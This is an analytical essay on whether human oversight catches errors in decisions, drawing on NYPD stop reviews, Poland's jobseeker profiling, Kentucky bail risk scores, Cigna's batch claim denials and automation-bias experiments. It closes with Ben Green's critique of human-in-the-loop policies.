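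The jump has other possible explanations. The memo came one day after lawyers suing the city had asked a court for the same reform, and their trial was about to begin, so officers may have been nervous about it. That wouldn't easily explain a jump on one particular day, though. Officers could also have relabelled unsuccessful weapon stops as something else, but then the success rate for other kinds of stop should have fallen, and it didn't. The result also changed little when Mummolo looked only at officers in uniform, who would find it harder to hide a stop because the person could identify them.

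A higher success rate is only a rough measure of better decisions, because a lawful stop can find nothing. Mummolo found no evidence that the memo closed the gap in success rates between racial groups. Police also recovered fewer weapons in later years. He can't tell whether the memo caused this, because a new mayor, a new police commissioner and the court's judgment followed within a year. Homicides did not detectably increase.

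### Supervisors who approve almost everything

In August 2013 the court ruled that the NYPD's stops were unconstitutional and appointed a monitor. The department points out that reported stops have fallen from more than 680,000 in 2011 to fewer than 30,000 in 2025, according to Amsterdam News (2026). This drop of over 95% does not settle the matter, because the aim was not to reduce the number of stops.

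Supervisors, however, do little to correct the stops that remain. The court's monitor, Denerstein (2026), in *2025 End of Year Monitor Update*, compared four sets of reviewers for the first half of 2025:

| Reviewer | Stops judged lawful | Frisks judged lawful | Searches judged lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' own supervisors | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| Senior officers in the command | 92% | 88% | 86% |
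| NYPD's central auditors | 92% | 81% | 82% |
| Court's monitor | 89% | 73% | 73% |

The reviewers furthest from the officer found the most violations, and the supervisors who signed the forms found the fewest. The central auditors had once been almost as lenient as the supervisors, but their findings moved closer to the monitor's after they worked with her team. This suggests that training and outside comparison can change a reviewer's standard, even inside the same organisation.

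Officers' self-initiated stops were lawful 79% of the time, compared with 97% for stops that followed a radio call. In some special units that mostly make self-initiated stops, as few as 64% were lawful, yet supervisors rejected only about 1%. Another type of unit, the Community Response Teams, did not undergo the required internal audits between 2023 and March 2026, according to Amsterdam News.

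Few officers faced consequences even when the department's own auditors found an unlawful stop. Denerstein traced 305 such cases:

- In 150, commanders gave the officer instructions.
- In 97, they did nothing.
- In 29, they rejected the auditors' finding.
- In 21, they made an entry in a performance-feedback system.
- In 8, they imposed formal discipline.

Fewer than 3% of the cases therefore led to formal discipline. The NYPD Monitor's *Twenty-Sixth Report of the Independent Monitor* (2025) had already described discipline for unconstitutional stops as minimal or non-existent.

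Reviews in one part of Brooklyn suggest that stronger consequences may get police officers to document their stops. Police headquarters summoned the area's commanders to a review in December 2024 because officers were not doing so. The commanders mostly responded with instructions, and a second review in January found the same failures. By the third, in March, they had disciplined officers, transferred some and disbanded a team. Reviewers then found only two encounters, or 1%, in which an officer had failed to complete a required form. Ten months later, headquarters called the same commanders back because they had stopped disciplining officers who repeatedly broke the rules. The improvement may owe as much to the unusual attention on this one district as to the discipline, and the reviewers worked for the police.

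An officer can also avoid the procedure by not filling in the form. In October 2026 the NYPD Monitor published an audit of body-camera recordings, which found that officers had not reported 26% of the stops in the sample. After adjusting the sample to match the mix of encounters across the city, the monitor estimated that officers had not reported more than 5,500 stops in 2025, or 18%. The adjusted figure for 2022 was 40%. The monitor could estimate how many reasons were missing only because the cameras had recorded the unreported stops.

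### Making it harder to disagree

The doctor and the police officer had to justify taking an action, whereas people in Poland and Kentucky faced procedural friction when they disagreed with a computer's output.

Poland introduced a scoring system for unemployed people in 2014. Software used 24 pieces of information, including age, disability and answers from an interview, to place each person in one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the employment office could offer, and people in the third had the fewest options. Clerks could change the result but reportedly did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to official figures that the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, published in 2015.

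Jędrzej Niklas, who researched the system for Panoptykon, attributed the low override rate to a lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. These reasons are plausible, but the low rate doesn't prove that clerks deferred too much, because they might have agreed with most of the profiles. To find out, the employment offices could have asked experienced clerks to assess a sample of people without seeing the computer's results, then counted how often their assessments differed from the computer's. The rate may also understate disagreement, because a clerk who wanted a different profile could record an interview answer differently instead of overriding the result.

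Accountability for the system came from outside bodies and owed little to the clerks' power to override it. Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the law, and in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal found that the government had wrongly used a regulation, rather than an act of parliament, to decide what data the system could use. The government abandoned the system the following year.

Judges in Kentucky departed far more freely from the computer's recommendations. A 2011 law required them to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. If the score was low or moderate, the law presumed release without money bail, and a judge who decided otherwise had to give a reason.

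*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that the Kentucky law changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly, and even that change wore off as judges returned to their old habits. Neither missed court dates nor crimes by released defendants decreased. Requiring judges to give a reason for departing from the presumption did not keep them close to it, so friction on disagreement does not always produce obedience. Kentucky judges are elected and have wide discretion, whereas the Polish clerks had supervisors to worry about, and the effort of giving a reason matters much less to people who expect no one to question it.

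Alex Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that judges were more likely to override the new presumption for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same moderate score. Judges in counties with larger white populations also followed the presumption more closely, which widened the racial gap further. The written reasons alone would hardly have revealed these disparities, because a judge could plausibly call almost any defendant a flight risk.

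In later work, Albright found that a recommendation to release made judges considerably more lenient in borderline cases. She argues that the recommendation protects judges from blame, because they can point to it if a defendant they release commits a violent crime. This protection may be useful if fear of blame had kept harmless people in jail, but it also lets the judge and the software's designers refer critics to each other when a release goes wrong.

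### Denials signed in 1.2 seconds

Some laws require a human decision without ensuring that the human examines the case. Many US states require a doctor to be involved when a health insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the insurer Cigna met this requirement. A system called PxDx checked whether the test or treatment on a claim was on Cigna's list of those accepted for the diagnosis. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor to refuse.

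Internal records showed that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes reading each file. A former Cigna doctor said that he and his colleagues approved refusals in batches of 50 without opening the patients' files.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes, did not use AI, and helped to pay doctors faster for common, cheap procedures. It also said that nobody went without care because the review took place after treatment. Cigna's description of the tool is fair, but even if nobody went without care, patients may have to pay the bill.

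Cigna could better argue that when a test is never appropriate for a particular diagnosis, paying a doctor to read the file wastes money because the doctor will reach the same answer as the software. But then the insurer should call the refusal an automatic rule, publish the rule and answer for its errors. A doctor's signature leads the patient to believe that someone has considered her case. It may also discourage her from appealing. Cigna reportedly predicted in an internal document that only about 5% of patients would appeal.

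Patients filed a class action in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the reviews were lawful.

In this case, the record of how long each doctor spent was more informative than the sign-off itself. The average of 1.2 seconds shows that nobody read the files, though even a five-minute average would not prove that anyone had read them carefully. Review times are useful for detecting the worst cases but are a poor measure of quality, particularly once reviewers know they are being timed.

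### Speed bumps for users of AI

Unlike Cigna's records, experiments on AI assistance can measure whether people notice a wrong answer. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the consulting firm Accenture asked people to write summaries of companies with the help of a language model. Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* describes three randomly assigned versions of the tool. One displayed the model's text normally. The others used either two or three kinds of coloured highlighting to mark, for example, statements that might be false or information the model had left out.

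The researchers judged two kinds of highlighting best. With these, users found more errors and omissions than with plain text and took little extra time. Users did not generally report that the highlighting had made them more accurate, which led the researchers to suspect overconfidence. But Stackpole gives no sample size, error rates or times, so readers cannot tell how large the benefit was.

The coloured highlighting in the experiment both slowed people down and marked where errors were likely, so people who found more of the mistakes marked in orange may have benefited only from the hint. A fairer test of friction would compare useful highlighting with an equally long pause, or with highlighting in random places.

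In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to choose before seeing the advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with designs that simply displayed the advice and an explanation, though they still accepted some. Participants disliked the most effective designs the most, so a company that chose its software by user satisfaction would probably remove them.

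Where the extra work falls can matter more than how much there is. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Some participants only had to mark errors, while others also had to supply the corrections, which made disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing with it. Those who had to supply corrections became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. The participants who were most sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably, whatever else the researchers varied.

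The result supports asking reviewers for the same short explanation whether or not they agree with the machine. But the extra work in the experiment was making a correction, not writing a reason, and participants had less at stake than a doctor or benefits officer would.

Training people to check AI advice may not be enough to protect them from its errors. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to check its answers. The doctors worked through six cases and could choose whether to consult a language model's advice. For one group, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the group with sound advice. The experiment did not test a way to close this gap of 11.6 percentage points.

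The effect may also grow as people get used to a system. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports from his own research that people who received direct answers relied on the system more over time than people whose tools supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, they missed even obvious errors. A short trial with alert participants could therefore overestimate how well a human check will work after a year of mostly correct answers.

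People can make fewer mistakes with an automated aid when they expect to have to justify their decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students operate a flight simulation with an aid that sometimes failed. Students who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions afterwards followed fewer wrong prompts than the rest and missed fewer events that the aid had failed to report. The experiment is old and its participants were students, but it tests accountability directly, while most newer designs test only attention.

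### Answering for the process or the outcome

Expecting to explain oneself doesn't always improve judgment. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the psychological research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that the results depend heavily on the audience and the timing. People think most carefully if they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to someone who:

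- is well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask;
- cares about accuracy;
- has views that they can't guess;
- will judge how they reached the decision more than how it turned out.

People who know what the audience wants tend to supply it, and those who have already committed themselves spend their effort defending the decision.

An NYPD officer's write-up of a stop for a sergeant doesn't meet several of these conditions. The officer has already made the stop and can guess the sergeant's opinion, since sergeants approve 99% of stops. In 2013, when the memo was new, officers didn't know how supervisors would react, which may be one reason they immediately became more cautious. The doctors in the antibiotic trial had usually chosen a prescription by the time the box appeared, but they could still cancel the prescription, and they couldn't know which colleague would read the note.

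The last condition distinguishes process accountability from outcome accountability. A judge who is accountable for her process has to show that she considered the relevant facts before releasing a defendant, while one who is accountable for outcomes is blamed if the defendant commits a crime, however sensible the decision was. In many of the experiments that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed, people who answered for outcomes became defensive and persisted with failing choices, while those who answered for the process weighed the evidence more evenly. A judge who fears a bad outcome can also protect herself by detaining almost everyone, since nobody will learn which of the detained defendants would have behaved well.

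Tetlock later co-wrote a study that qualified this finding. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Those who answered for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. However, those who answered for their reasoning shared knowledge that was more useful to others. People who answered for both had some of each advantage.

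Feedback probably explains the difference. Forecasters learned repeatedly whether they had been right, so they could discover which methods worked. A reviewer who checks an AI system's refusals of benefits may never hear what happened to the claimants. Where results arrive quickly and fairly, an organisation can sensibly judge its reviewers by their accuracy. Otherwise it has to judge how they work, by examining a few cases in depth rather than relying on a checklist.

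### Ben Green's case against human oversight

Most rules on government AI assume that a person who checks the output will catch its mistakes. The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require or encourage such checks and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. His argument has three steps:

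1. People generally can't do what the policies ask of them. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and they often override it when it is right.
2. The requirement nevertheless reassures the public, so governments can adopt flawed or controversial systems that they might otherwise have to abandon.
3. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person who approved the output, although the agency and the supplier chose the system.

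The Cigna sign-offs fit the second step well, because the doctors added almost no judgment but their involvement made an automatic process look like a medical one. Spatola calls this kind of oversight "procedural theater". The Polish case also fits, because the clerks' power to change a profile let the government describe the system as only an aid to human decisions.

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) later compared these with the correct scores and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. This held even when they needed a supervisor's approval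 to depart from it.

The hotline workers had spoken to the caller or read the family's records, so they had information they could use to question the score, whereas Cigna's doctors did not open the file. Human checks can evidently work if the reviewer has information the machine lacks, has time to use it and can act on it. Defenders of oversight can also argue that removing the human doesn't make a flawed system less flawed, and that even a weak check might catch obvious errors.

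That reply is convincing for a system already in use, but much less so as a reason to adopt one, and adoption is Green's main concern. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and then show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the system. If the evidence is lacking, the agency would have to change the design or give up the plan. This puts the burden on the people who choose the system. It could also delay useful systems, because good experiments take time. An agency might also meet the requirement by running its trial on unusually attentive staff.

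An agency could run a simple test by secretly inserting cases with known errors into its reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch. It could repeat the test after six months to see whether the reviewers have grown used to agreeing with the AI. The EU could apply the same test to the AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric identification. If each reviewer alone catches 60% of false matches, two working independently should catch 84%. If the second usually copies the first, the figure will stay near 60%.
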